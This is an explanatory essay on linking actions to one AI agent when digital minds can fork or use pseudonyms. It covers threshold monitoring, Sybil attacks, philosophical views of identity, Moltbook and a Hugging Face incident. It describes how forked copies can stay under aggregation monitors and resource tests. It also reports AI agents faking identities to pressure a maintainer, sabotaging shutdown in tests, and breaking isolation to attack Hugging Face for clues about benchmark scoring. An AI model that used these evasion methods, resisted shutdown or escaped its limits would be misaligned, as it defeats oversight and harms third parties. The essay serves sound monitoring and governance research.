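# Attributing actions to one agent when digital minds can fork and use pseudonymous copies

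## Why monitoring depends on linking actions to a source

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome "to the agents and principals whose actions produced it". An agent here is an AI system that plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. With a single agent, attribution mostly requires good records. It is harder when many agents contribute to one result, and harder still when the agent is a digital mind that can copy itself, because the number of actors can then change partway through. A digital mind is any mind that runs as software, whether an AI system or an emulated brain (a working simulation of a particular person's brain). The term does not assume consciousness.

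Some harms come from a single bad act, which a monitor can judge in isolation. Others build up from acts that look harmless one at a time, such as a run of small purchases, or a series of innocent questions whose answers together make a dangerous recipe. The common defence against this second kind of harm is aggregation-based monitoring, which judges the actions from each source by their sum or combination. The total is of little use unless the monitor knows which actions came from the same source. Banks already use this kind of monitoring. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on responsibility for AI agents, points to the "Know Your Customer" rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable persons so that investigators can spot money laundering and fraud.

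### A threshold and five copies

Suppose a material has ordinary uses in small amounts and dangerous ones in bulk. A monitor keeps a running total for each buyer and flags anyone who reaches 100 units. A digital mind wants 150. Buying that much under one name would trigger the flag, so it forks into five copies, and each copy opens an account under its own name and buys 30 units. Together the copies hold 150 units, but the highest total on any account is 30, so the monitor applies its rule correctly and flags nobody.

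Lowering the threshold does not solve this. A threshold of 30 would catch these five accounts, along with every legitimate customer who needs 30 units, and the mind could avoid it by forking into ten copies that buy 15 units each. In general, a buyer who controls n names can collect up to n × (T − 1) units without being flagged, where T is the threshold in whole units. With a threshold of 100, that is 99 units with one name, 495 with five and 9,900 with a hundred. The threshold limits the buyer's total only if something limits n or the monitor can group the names that belong to the same buyer.

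A cap on total sales fails for a different reason. It would count the 150 units that left the warehouse, but honest customers' purchases also count toward it, so a high total does not show that anyone in particular holds a lot.

If every purchase by the five copies carried the same meaningless mark, the monitor could add the purchases up and would raise a flag at the fourth, when the total rose from 90 to 120. The mark wouldn't have to reveal who the mind is, where it runs or who owns it.

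The example assumes that the copies pool what they buy. If they acted independently after the fork, 150 units split among the five of them might be no more worrying than 150 units split among five strangers. Whether the monitor should treat the copies as one buyer therefore depends partly on what they still share and partly on what one thinks happens to identity in a fork, and philosophers disagree about that.

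### Instances, forks and lineages

An instance is one running process of a digital mind, with its own context and memory. One AI model can run as many instances at once, and Reid and colleagues treat each as an agent that "behaves as a distinct entity".

A fork occurs when one running mind becomes two or more that share a past and then run separately. Definitions differ on whether the original survives. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a technical scheme for controlling what such agents may do, a fork replaces one predecessor, which does not stay active, with at least two children. Other writers let the original keep running alongside its copies. Here the word covers both cases, because a monitor that counts names has the same problem in each. A lineage is a founding mind and all the copies descended from it. In the example, the lineage holds 150 units and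 no single instance holds more than 30.

Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story, set in 2030, that shows how quickly it can become hard to count agents. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult other companies' AI systems, while a cluster of cheap open-source agents probes the neighbourhood's access points. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been running partly over a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist. An instance that nobody claims, with a build number that nobody recognises, authorised the route. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

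They distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator might want to establish. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human principal. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself, as a unit with coherent goals, so that the agent that misbehaved can be penalized. In the story, even thin identity can't be established, because nobody can say whose agent the unclaimed instance was. The buyer with five accounts poses a slightly different problem, because the monitor only needs to know that the accounts belong together. It could then add up the purchases without finding a human owner or settling what the copies ultimately want.

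### Names, and tying two actions together

Linkage means establishing that two actions have the same source, whether or not the source is identified. Deanonymization means identifying who took an anonymous or pseudonymous action. People often confuse the two, and three more terms help distinguish them.

An anonymous action carries no name, while a pseudonymous action carries a persistent name with no public tie to the identity behind it. If a novelist publishes ten books under one pen name, readers know that the books have the same author and can judge them as a body of work without knowing who the author is. Two actions are unlinkable when an observer cannot tell whether they came from the same source.

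The everyday word "anonymous" does not distinguish between the ways these properties can combine. Two unsigned letters in the same handwriting are both anonymous and linkable. If the novelist takes a second pen name, readers can still link the books under each name to each other, but not to the books under the other name. The five copies are in the same position, because the monitor can add up everything each account buys but cannot link the accounts to one another.

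Linkage and deanonymization are separate in principle, but linkage makes deanonymization easier. Each action an observer adds to a linked set gives more clues about the actor, such as the hours it is awake or the places it orders from, and a long enough record under a pseudonym may point to only one candidate. Anyone who wants more linkage for safety has to weigh that benefit against the risk to anonymity.

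Proposals for linking actions without naming anyone often use two cryptographic tools. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a buyer could show that it holds a valid licence without showing which one. Signatures link everything signed with the same key, but a mind can make a new key for every purchase. A secret key is also data, so unless something keeps it out of reach, a mind that forks can give it to every copy. A signature then shows only that some member of the lineage signed.

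### Three ways for linkage to fail

A seller who looks back over five accounts with 30 units each could be looking at any of three histories.

In one case, a single instance opened five accounts under different names and used them in turn. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and a formal result from 2002 showed that an open system can hardly rule it out without a central authority to vouch for identities. The names falsely suggest five buyers where there is one. The instance runs all five accounts with one memory and one plan, and usually from one place, so an investigator who finds that place has found the whole operation.

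In another case, the mind forked into five separate processes, and each opened one account. The names are in a sense honest, since five instances really are acting, and a copy that denies controlling the other four accounts is telling the truth. The copies may run on different machines in different countries, and they may never exchange a message, because each already remembers any plan made before the fork. An investigator will therefore find no single controller, and may find no messages between the copies to intercept.

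The remaining possibility is that five minds with no common origin agreed to buy 30 units each and pool them. Reid and colleagues discuss several versions of such cooperation, including agents with different principals that drift into collusion, and groups of specialised agents that together acquire a dangerous capability none of them has alone. Even a perfect tool for tracing actions to a common source would not help here, because no common source exists. The monitor lacks evidence of an agreement, a problem that conspiracy and cartel law has long dealt with among humans.

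This section deals with two problems specific to forks and pseudonyms: one actor can use many names, and one actor can become many. The line between forked copies of one actor and separate actors who cooperate is not sharp. Copies that forked a minute ago differ by a minute of memory, while copies that forked ten years ago may have no more in common than old colleagues. A rule that permanently treats every lineage as a single buyer will therefore eventually add up the purchases of copies that have little to do with each other.

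### Many names in practice

One person acting under many names is already a common problem, and AI agents can now do the same. The *Incident Report* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in August 2026 describes an AI agent that created fake online identities during a cyber test and used them to pressure a software maintainer, who refused to approve its malicious code. The agent had open internet access, and some safeguards were switched off.

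The largest public example by number of agents is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone who knew where to look could access its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The researchers wrote that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

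The average of 88 agents per owner should be read with caution. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own AI agent to register a million users. If the 1.5 million agents include those, the rest average about 29 per owner. The figure of 17,000 owners is also not quite a count of people, since some agents may have had no owner on record and some people may have had several owner records. Reid and colleagues more cautiously describe it as the number of human principals that the researchers could establish. Even with these caveats, the 1.5 million figure does not measure how many independent actors were on the site, because one man reportedly had a million users registered.

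A single name on Moltbook could also stand for several actors. The open database exposed every registered agent's access credentials, so an outsider could, according to Wiz, post as any of them. A monitor that relied on names would have combined the actions of different actors and might have flagged an innocent party for all of them.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32.4 percent of the total he analysed, almost all of them on February 5. On the 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that a single person ran all four accounts. His text analysis weakens this conclusion, because the comments were more varied than those of a typical account, which he takes to suggest either several operators or one who varied the wording on purpose. The timing makes common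 control likely but does not show how many people were involved. In his larger dataset, 39 percent of the comments had a blank author field, so a monitor that keeps totals per author cannot use them.

Moltbook tried limiting each account to 100 comments a day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) dates the cap to January 31 and reports no visible effect. Li's four accounts far exceeded it. Even strict enforcement would have limited each agent but not its owner, since someone with 88 agents could still have posted 8,800 comments a day.

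Moltbook asked a human to vouch for each agent by email and with a post on X, but this did not establish whether different X accounts belonged to different people. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles by early March, 99.99 percent of them with exactly one agent. They interpreted this as independent pairs of one human and one agent, with no bot farms. But they also found that 71.1 percent of the X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a biography, and that the median account had no followers. A person who opened fifty such accounts would appear in the data as fifty independent owners.

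Meta bought Moltbook that month. In a post quoted by The Decoder, Meta executive Vishal Shah said the appeal was a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". But about seven in ten of the accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined were linked to a blank profile.

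## What counts as one agent after a fork

A monitor adding up what five copies buy could group the purchases by agent, but after a fork, "the same agent" could mean one running process, every copy of a popular AI model, or several things in between. The choice also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong, and a unit that works for totaling purchases may not work for assigning blame.

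### Six candidate units

The smallest unit that could count as one agent is the instance. A monitor that counts by instance would record a total of 30 for each of the five copies and would not combine them into 150.

Counting by model weights has the opposite problem, because it groups too many instances together. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and every instance of the model uses the same set. The five copies would share one total, but so would everyone else who uses the model. If 10,000 households each let the same commercial assistant buy one unit, the total would be 10,000 even though nobody would hold a dangerous amount.

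A persona is a character that a model takes on, with its own manner and values. Counting by persona groups instances that behave like the same character, wherever they run. Counting by lineage groups a founding mind with all its copies, which gives the correct 150 in the example. Counting by shared goals groups processes that are working toward the same ends, so it includes an unrelated accomplice and leaves out a copy whose goals have changed. Finally, counting by human principal groups every agent that acts for one person or organisation.

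The machine that software runs on is a poor unit for attributing actions, even though it is the nearest equivalent to the body, the natural unit for a human. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains why for large language models, the text-producing systems behind most current AI agents. A provider may process one turn of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip often handles several conversations at once. Counting actions by machine would therefore split one agent's actions across several totals and mix them with those of other agents.

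### Answering for what happened before the fork

Suppose a mind forges a licence at noon. At one o'clock it forks into two copies, A and B, and the original does not survive. At two o'clock B uses the licence to buy a restricted material while A is doing something else. Someone has to answer for each of these acts.

The classic starting point is the chapter on identity that John Locke added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He called "person" a "forensic term, appropriating actions and their merit", meaning that the concept exists to assign acts, and praise or blame for them, to someone. For Locke, I am the person who did a past act if I am conscious of it as mine, whatever has happened to my body since. On this view, A and B both answer for forging the licence because both remember it, but only B remembers the purchase, so only B answers for that. Locke compared punishing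 someone for an act he has no consciousness of to punishing one twin for what the other did, just because they look alike.

Memory is an unreliable basis for blame if a mind can edit its own. A could delete its memory of the hour before the fork and would then, on Locke's account, no longer be the person who forged the licence. Locke thought that, in the similar case of a drunkard who remembers nothing, courts may punish him anyway, because they can prove the act and he cannot prove that he doesn't remember it. An investigator might be able to confirm the gap in a digital mind's memory, but the gap would hardly excuse a mind that had made it on purpose.

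Saying that A and B are each the forger also raises a logical problem, because it implies that they are the same person, and once they lead separate lives they plainly are not. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a human version in which surgeons divide his brain and put one half into the body of each of his two brothers. Both survivors have his memories and character. He cannot be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, rather than identity. This connection comes in degrees and can hold between one earlier person and two later ones. He applied this to desert as well, arguing that a convict with only weak connections to the person who committed the crime may deserve less punishment. By that standard A and B are fully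 answerable at five past one, and perhaps much less so after decades of separate life.

In *Survival and Identity*, David Lewis (1976) tried to show that identity and connection coincide. He treated a person as a series of momentary stages and allowed two persons to share some of them, as two roads can share a stretch. On this view, the forgery case involved two persons all along, who shared every stage until one o'clock. Both persons forged the licence, but only one made the purchase. Lewis added that the right way to count depends on the purpose. Someone crossing the shared stretch has only one road to cross, even if the map shows two. His view is awkward for anyone counting in real time, because the number of persons present at noon depends on whether a fork happens an hour later.

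David Shoemaker's *Responsibility Without Identity* (2012) argues that owning an action is different from being identical to whoever performed it. More than one person can own the same action, so A and B can both own the forgery even if neither is the forger. This challenges the assumption that creates the puzzle. Most people agree that nobody should answer for someone else's act, and they take this to mean that the person who answers must be the individual who acted.

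These philosophers disagree about what a fork does to identity, but their accounts have largely the same implications for this case. Both branches are responsible for the forgery, and A is not responsible for B's purchase merely because they used to be one mind. A may still be responsible for it on other grounds. If the mind forged the licence in order to buy the material, and forked so that one copy could buy it, A formed that plan as much as B did. A is then like a human who plans a robbery and stays at home while a partner carries it out. If B thought of the purchase only after the fork, A had no part in it. If A abandoned the plan and warned the seller, it would be hard to blame A for much beyond the forgery.

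On this view, a guilty mind that forks into a hundred copies becomes a hundred guilty parties. Blame can multiply among humans too. When ten people plan a fraud together, each can be fully to blame, though under rules of joint liability the victim recovers the loss only once.

### Anna and Betty

Courts also use penalties to discourage the next offence, and for that purpose an agent's goals matter more than its past. Arbel and colleagues base their idea of thick identity on this. They argue that thin identity, which links an AI's action to a human principal, would leave too many agents with no reason to behave. They compare it to holding only Wal-Mart liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. The company can't watch every employee all the time, but the employee can choose not to commit the crime. AI agents likewise make many decisions that their owners neither see nor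 predict, so the law needs a way to influence the agents directly, and a penalty does this only if it reaches the agent whose goals led to the harm.

Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. In one version, Betty does not care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna does not change Betty's behaviour, and the law has to treat the twins as two agents. In the other version, both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, so Anna will confess to things Betty did or give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both when either offends.

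Whether a fine deters the twins depends on their goals. Suppose an offence earns 10 and whoever is caught pays a fine of 15. A selfish Betty who expects to pay the fine herself would lose 5, so she has reason to refrain. But if the twins care only that one of them succeeds, and Anna pays the fine while Betty keeps the 10, the fine gives them no reason to refrain. Raising it to 50 would not help as long as Anna alone pays it.

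The same test applies to copies. Arbel and colleagues point out that some goals are indexical, meaning that the agent must achieve them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If a mind that wants to be rich forks, the result is two rivals who each want the money, but if it wants a certain dam built, the result is two colleagues who do not mind which of them builds it. These two forks can look identical from outside, with the same weights and memories, yet the first produces two agents and the second produces one.

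Arbel and colleagues name six difficulties in finding where one set of goals ends and another begins. A swarm, such as the assistant in their story and its seventeen copies, may not divide neatly into bundles of beliefs and desires. Systems from different companies can work together so closely that knowing which model each one runs on doesn't help to tell agents apart. An agent may receive new weights, then new instructions, then new memories, until nothing of the original is left, like the ship of Theseus. A general rule is hard to find because some instances exist for only one task while others run for years. A copy may receive only the weights, or also the system prompt (the standing instructions a model starts with), or the entire conversation so far, and two copies may each receive different parts. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so outsiders have to infer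 them from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

That last difficulty is the most serious for a monitor, because the agents it most needs to group together also have the most reason to look separate, for example by denying that they communicate. Arbel and colleagues try to avoid the problem by proposing companies run by AI systems. The systems in a company would share its property, so they would have a reason to admit only others with the same goals.

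### Conversations, weights and characters

Philosophers who ask where the mind is in a language model mostly look for something smaller than the model and larger than a single step of computation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent", which behaves as if it had beliefs and desires and is tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin set out his reasons for not choosing the model itself. A model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. It stays the same during a conversation, whereas the thing the user talks to changes. It also behaves too differently across contexts for a single set of beliefs and desires to fit it.

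Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if the provider switches to a different model halfway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation, so on their view switching models brings in a second mind. Whichever view is better philosophy, the thread is the better unit for a running total, because otherwise a buyer could clear its record by changing models between purchases.

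Beckmann and Butlin report a more sceptical view from Jonathan Birch, who thinks that a language model contains no lasting individual because one step of computation passes little to the next except the transcript. They reply that a model also stores internal results for each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, which they put at no more than a twentieth of the size of the leading models, each of 80 layers has 8 attention heads that look back at 100 tokens when predicting what follows the 101st. This makes 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. That is much more information than the transcript contains, though a sceptic could still ask whether a large flow of information amounts to a mind.

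If a conversation forks after 1,000 tokens, both continuations can use the same stored results for those 1,000, and each then adds its own. The shared part is like Lewis's shared stretch of road. Two fresh conversations with the same model share weights but no past, so they are not a fork in the sense used here, even though people often call them copies.

Beckmann and Butlin take two findings about personas as support for two further candidates for what counts as one agent. One candidate is a persona within a single conversation, and the other is a persona across all the conversations in which a model produces it. The first finding is that models have persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to character traits. The second is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives a model a broadly "evil" character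 that shows up in unrelated conversations.

Treating a persona as one agent would be useful for some kinds of monitoring. If one bad round of training produces the same malicious character in a thousand conversations, the resulting acts have a common cause, even though the instances never had any contact. But a persona is weak evidence about who did what. Beckmann and Butlin note that prompts can change a model's behaviour radically within a conversation, so a mind could avoid having its acts counted under a persona by acting out of character. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) distinguishes talking like a stable self from being organised like one. An agent might state its role at one step and its limits at another, without both ever being active when it makes a decision. The paper's method for checking this uses detailed records of how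 the agent ran, which a seller or an outside monitor would seldom have.

### Where a model draws its own boundary

A mind may have its own view of which copies count as itself, and that view can affect what it does. *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and others, explores the identities a language model could adopt and tests how stable they are by asking a range of models to rate switching from one to another. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a LessWrong post, extended the test to identities that contradict themselves. It gave models such an identity in the system prompt and then offered them a coherent one. Some models still preferred to keep the identity they had. This pattern was weaker in more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it did not disappear. If a few lines of instruction can give a model a contradictory identity that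 it then prefers to keep, a monitor learns little from the model's statement that a copy is or isn't "me".

Behaviour is better evidence. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, of whether models would resist being switched off. In the initial runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. When the researchers reworded the instruction to refer to shutting down the machine rather than the model, o3 resisted less, but no other model they tested did. In another variation, they told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose in every model that had already shown some, although the effect was smaller.

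Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, because a model that resists shutdown more when no copy will survive seems to count copies as partly itself. But the added sentence also said that the model would never run again, and such a dramatic warning might increase resistance regardless of how the model regards its copies. A cleaner test would vary only the number of surviving copies. If their reading is right, shutting down one copy is a weak threat to a mind that has others running.

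### The same cases for every unit

Four invented cases and one real one show how the units differ. In the first, the five copies form a plan, fork and buy 30 units each for the same owner. In the second, two copies forked ten years ago and now have different owners, characters and aims. In the third, a mind forks, both branches buy some of the material for the same owner, and the branches then merge into one process with both sets of memories. In the fourth, two recent copies work for different owners and made no plan before the fork. They never exchange a message, but they reason alike. Each decides to stockpile the material for the same end. The fifth is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The table gives the number of separate totals a monitor would keep.

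| Unit | Plan, then fork | Diverged long ago | Merged branches | No messages | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 5 | 2 | 3 or more | 2 | about 700 |
| Model weights | 1, with all other users | 1, or 2 after retraining | 1, with all other users | 1, with all other users | 2 |
| Persona | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | unknown |
| Lineage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 700, or at most 2 |
| Shared goals | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | roughly 1 |
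| Human principal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Needed for adding up risk | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting agents by shared goals gives the right number every time, but partly because the case descriptions include the copies' goals, which a real monitor would have to find out. Counting by persona does as well in the invented cases only because character and goals always change together in them. Counting by lineage doesn't require inferring goals or character, and among the invented cases it is wrong only about the copies that diverged long ago, but it does worse on the Hugging Face attack.

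When two branches merge, the monitor has to count purchases from before the fork only once. Suppose the mind bought 40 units before the fork, after which one branch bought 30 and the other 20. If each branch carries its full history, their records show 70 and 60. Adding these gives 130, which would set off an alarm at 100, but the merged mind has bought only 90, because the first 40 appear in both records. If only one branch stole something, the merged mind still remembers the theft as its own and should answer for it. Part of the merged mind is innocent, but nobody can punish the guilty part separately, and letting the whole mind off would allow any thief to escape punishment by merging with an honest copy.

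The fourth case separates blame from risk most clearly. Two copies with the same values, facing the same choice, can reach the same decision much as two calculators reach the same sum. Neither conspired, so neither is to blame for what the other bought. But the material still serves one purpose, so a monitor concerned with the danger should count both purchases together.

### The Hugging Face attack as a counting problem

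The best account of the real case is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues about how the benchmark would score them.

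There were about 700 attackers if each instance counts as one agent, but two if all instances with the same weights count as one. About 95 percent were instances of an internal research model and about 5 percent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was the principal of all of them, although its instructions had limited them to one specified weakness in each target.

It is unclear how to count these agents by lineage. OpenAI started them separately, so under a strict definition almost every agent was its own lineage. If the trained model counts as the founding mind, there were at most two lineages. The agents also passed plans to each other without forking. The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It chose a similar name to distinguish itself from the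 first, received a file of notes from it, and took over as coordinator, though the two had no shared past. The names also misled METR's investigators, who at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project.

The evidence for a single cluster with shared goals is fairly strong. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to the second PHASEONE agent. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the agents were instances of the same or similar models doing similar work. A monitor looking for clear agreements in the messages could miss much of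 this coordination.

Still, the cluster was not one mind, since each agent had its own task to pass and the agents sometimes came into conflict. According to the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one agent decided not to take part after concluding that another was probably uploading malicious datasets. Blaming "the swarm" would mean blaming that agent too. Blaming the weights would be broader still, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product, and the attack would count against every ordinary conversation people have with it.

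Different agents did different parts of the work. One found working Hugging Face credentials and later a way to make the company's server reveal files, a second reproduced that method, and a third ran its own code on the servers. Several of these steps were plainly wrong on their own, but a monitor that kept 700 separate totals would have had trouble seeing how far the whole operation had progressed.

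METR could assign acts to instances because OpenAI had kept transcripts of the runs. METR took 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The exact figures are uncertain because METR left much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes, and because at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified actions, though all the falsified actions METR found were small tests. A seller dealing with buyers on the open internet would have no transcripts to check.

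### Separate units for blame and for risk

The instance is the best unit to blame, provided that its record includes what its predecessors did before each fork. Under this rule, A and B are both to blame for the forgery, and only B is to blame for the purchase. The agent that refused to attack Hugging Face is not blamed. An instance can also be blamed for another's act if it helped plan it, but that depends on evidence about the plan, not on ancestry.

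If copies care only that one of them succeeds, a penalty has to reach all of them to have any deterrent effect, as Arbel and colleagues argue about the twins. Such a penalty may fall on a copy that did nothing wrong, so it would take good evidence of shared goals to justify it.

In principle, the right unit for adding up risk is the cluster of agents with shared goals, and lineage is the most practical substitute. Copies that have just forked almost certainly want the same things, so a monitor can assume they do until it learns otherwise. That assumption weakens as the copies diverge, but the time since the fork is only a rough guide to how far they have diverged. A copy that someone retrained last night may have less in common with its sibling than two copies that have done the same routine work for a decade have with each other. Lineage also misses accomplices with a different origin, such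 as the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that worked alongside OpenAI's research model, so a monitor needs other evidence to find them.

A coarse unit is easier to accept for risk than for blame because the mistakes do less harm. A monitor that wrongly groups two buyers usually causes a delayed order or a few questions, while a court that makes the same mistake punishes someone for an act that was not theirs. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated its research model, which stopped every instance, including any that had never seen the message board. That was a reasonable precaution, but it would have been a poor way to decide which agents had done wrong.

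## What a Sybil attack is, and how copying changes it

The seller with five suspicious accounts would not need to trace lineages if it could ensure that each buyer had only one name. Computer scientists met this problem in file-sharing networks, where strangers' computers store each other's data with nobody in charge. These networks keep each file on several machines in case one fails or its owner cheats, but this doesn't help if the machines are really one machine under several names. In *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur (2002) named the problem and showed why it is so hard to solve.

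### Entities and identities

Douceur's model separates entities from identities. An entity is whatever does the work, in his case a computer. An identity is a name that persists from one message to the next, such as a number derived from a public key. Each honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present as many as the system will accept. Ideally, the system accepts every honest identity and no counterfeit ones.

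In Douceur's model, all messages pass through a shared cloud, so an entity sees what others send but never the machines that sent it. Douceur deliberately left out direct cables, because an entity could use one to confirm that a separate machine sat at the other end. Otherwise, conditions in his model are better than on the real internet, since every message arrives on time and nobody can jam the network. This strengthens his negative results, because if entities cannot tell whether different names belong to different entities under these conditions, they are unlikely to manage it under worse ones.

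An entity can ask a trusted authority whether two names belong to different entities, test the names itself (direct validation), or rely on reports made under names it has already accepted (indirect validation). Douceur examined how well the last two methods work without a trusted authority.

### Testing resources

Two entities can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone. Douceur describes three such tests. In the first, a verifier accepts only replies that arrive within a short window, which limits how many messages a single connection can send. In the second, the verifier gives each name a large block of random data to store and later asks for excerpts. In the third, the verifier gives each name a puzzle that it can solve only by trial and error but that anyone can check in one step.

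Suppose the slowest honest customer's computer needs a minute to solve the puzzle, so the seller allows a minute. A computer five times as fast can solve five puzzles in that time and open five accounts. In general, an actor with k times the minimum resources can support k identities, rounded down. A well-designed test can limit the actor to about that many, but not fewer. Someone who rents a thousand times the minimum gets a thousand accounts, enough to buy 99,000 units without being flagged. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because the seller must either allow more time, which leaves the ratio the same, or shut out the slowest honest customers.

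The seller must also test all the names at once. If it tests them one at a time, even the slowest computer can solve the puzzles one after another and open 1,440 accounts a day. With a storage test, the seller can avoid this by requesting fresh excerpts indefinitely, but that would permanently tie up most of honest participants' disk space.

Vouching saves effort but gives attackers new ways to create false identities. Suppose a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it. An attacker with three times the minimum resources can pass three direct tests, then use those three names to vouch for as many others as it likes. An attacker with only the minimum can still succeed if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members, it can show one name to three of them, another name to the next three, and so on, until it has 33 names with three honest vouchers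 each. A network that could tolerate a third of its names being dishonest could then tolerate only about one dishonest member in 99. Reid and colleagues describe a similar trick with reputations. An AI agent uses three identities to report good dealings with a fourth, which then looks trustworthy to strangers.

Douceur concluded that tests and vouching can prevent Sybil attacks only if all entities have nearly equal resources, all of them test all names at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest or broken entities in the system. He thought these conditions unrealistic in a large system, so Sybil attacks remain possible without an authority. In some systems the authority is implicit. For example, a network that names computers by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy change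 to those addresses would undermine this safeguard.

### Why a fork passes honestly

Now suppose the five copies take the puzzle test, each on its own computer. Each solves one puzzle within the minute and opens one account. In Douceur's terms, they are five entities with one identity each, and his ideal system would accept them all.

A better resource test might expose a classical Sybil attack, in which one process runs all five accounts, but no improvement will expose a fork, because the copies are separate actors with a common origin. Resource tests measure how much computing power, storage or bandwidth a set of accounts has at a given moment, not where the software came from. One process on a fast computer, five copies on slow ones and five unrelated agents can all produce the same results.

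Among humans, the number of tasks being done at once is a reasonable guide to how many people are involved, because each person has one body and limited attention. Someone with five accounts will struggle to hold five live conversations at once. Copies of a digital mind can each hold their own, so a seller that telephoned all five account holders at the same moment would get a live response from each. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe attempts to design a test that a person could easily pass once but not twice, because memories of the first attempt would interfere with the second. The designs did not work reliably on humans. A digital mind could defeat even a perfect version by saving a copy of itself before the first test and sending a fresh duplicate to each sitting.

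Writers on AI agents use "Sybil attack" for several situations. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Security of Internet of Agents*, describe an attacker that swamps a vote with thousands of agents carrying forged "agent cards", the files agents use to introduce themselves. Better checks on the cards could stop that. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also applies the term to swarms of "individually-valid" identities under one adversary, where checking each card would find nothing wrong. In a case from *AI Identity* (2026), hundreds of instances inflate a count by presenting the same credential. The paper points out that this requires only computing power, whereas human collusion requires willing participants. Checking for repeated credentials would catch these instances, but not copies that had each obtained their own credential.

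### Computing power and money as limits

Copying does not reduce the computing power needed to solve puzzles. Five copies need as much to solve five puzzles as one process would, so the limit of k identities still holds. But that limit was already loose, and requiring a small amount of computation per name may not deter anyone.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) illustrates this with a reward of 10, shared equally among all the names that claim it. Other people hold three names, and each name costs 0.1 to create. A player with one name gets a quarter of the reward and nets 2.4, while a player with two gets two fifths and nets 3.8. Extending the calculation shows that the best choice is 14 names, which net about 6.8. One name would be best only if each cost at least 1.5, or 15 percent of the reward.

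Copying does reduce the labour of using many names. A human who wants fifty convincing accounts must write for all fifty or hire people to do it, which often takes more effort than opening them. A digital mind's forked copies can do the writing themselves. Differences in computing power also matter more when a computational puzzle has to be easy enough for one customer's old phone while other customers are digital minds running in data centres.

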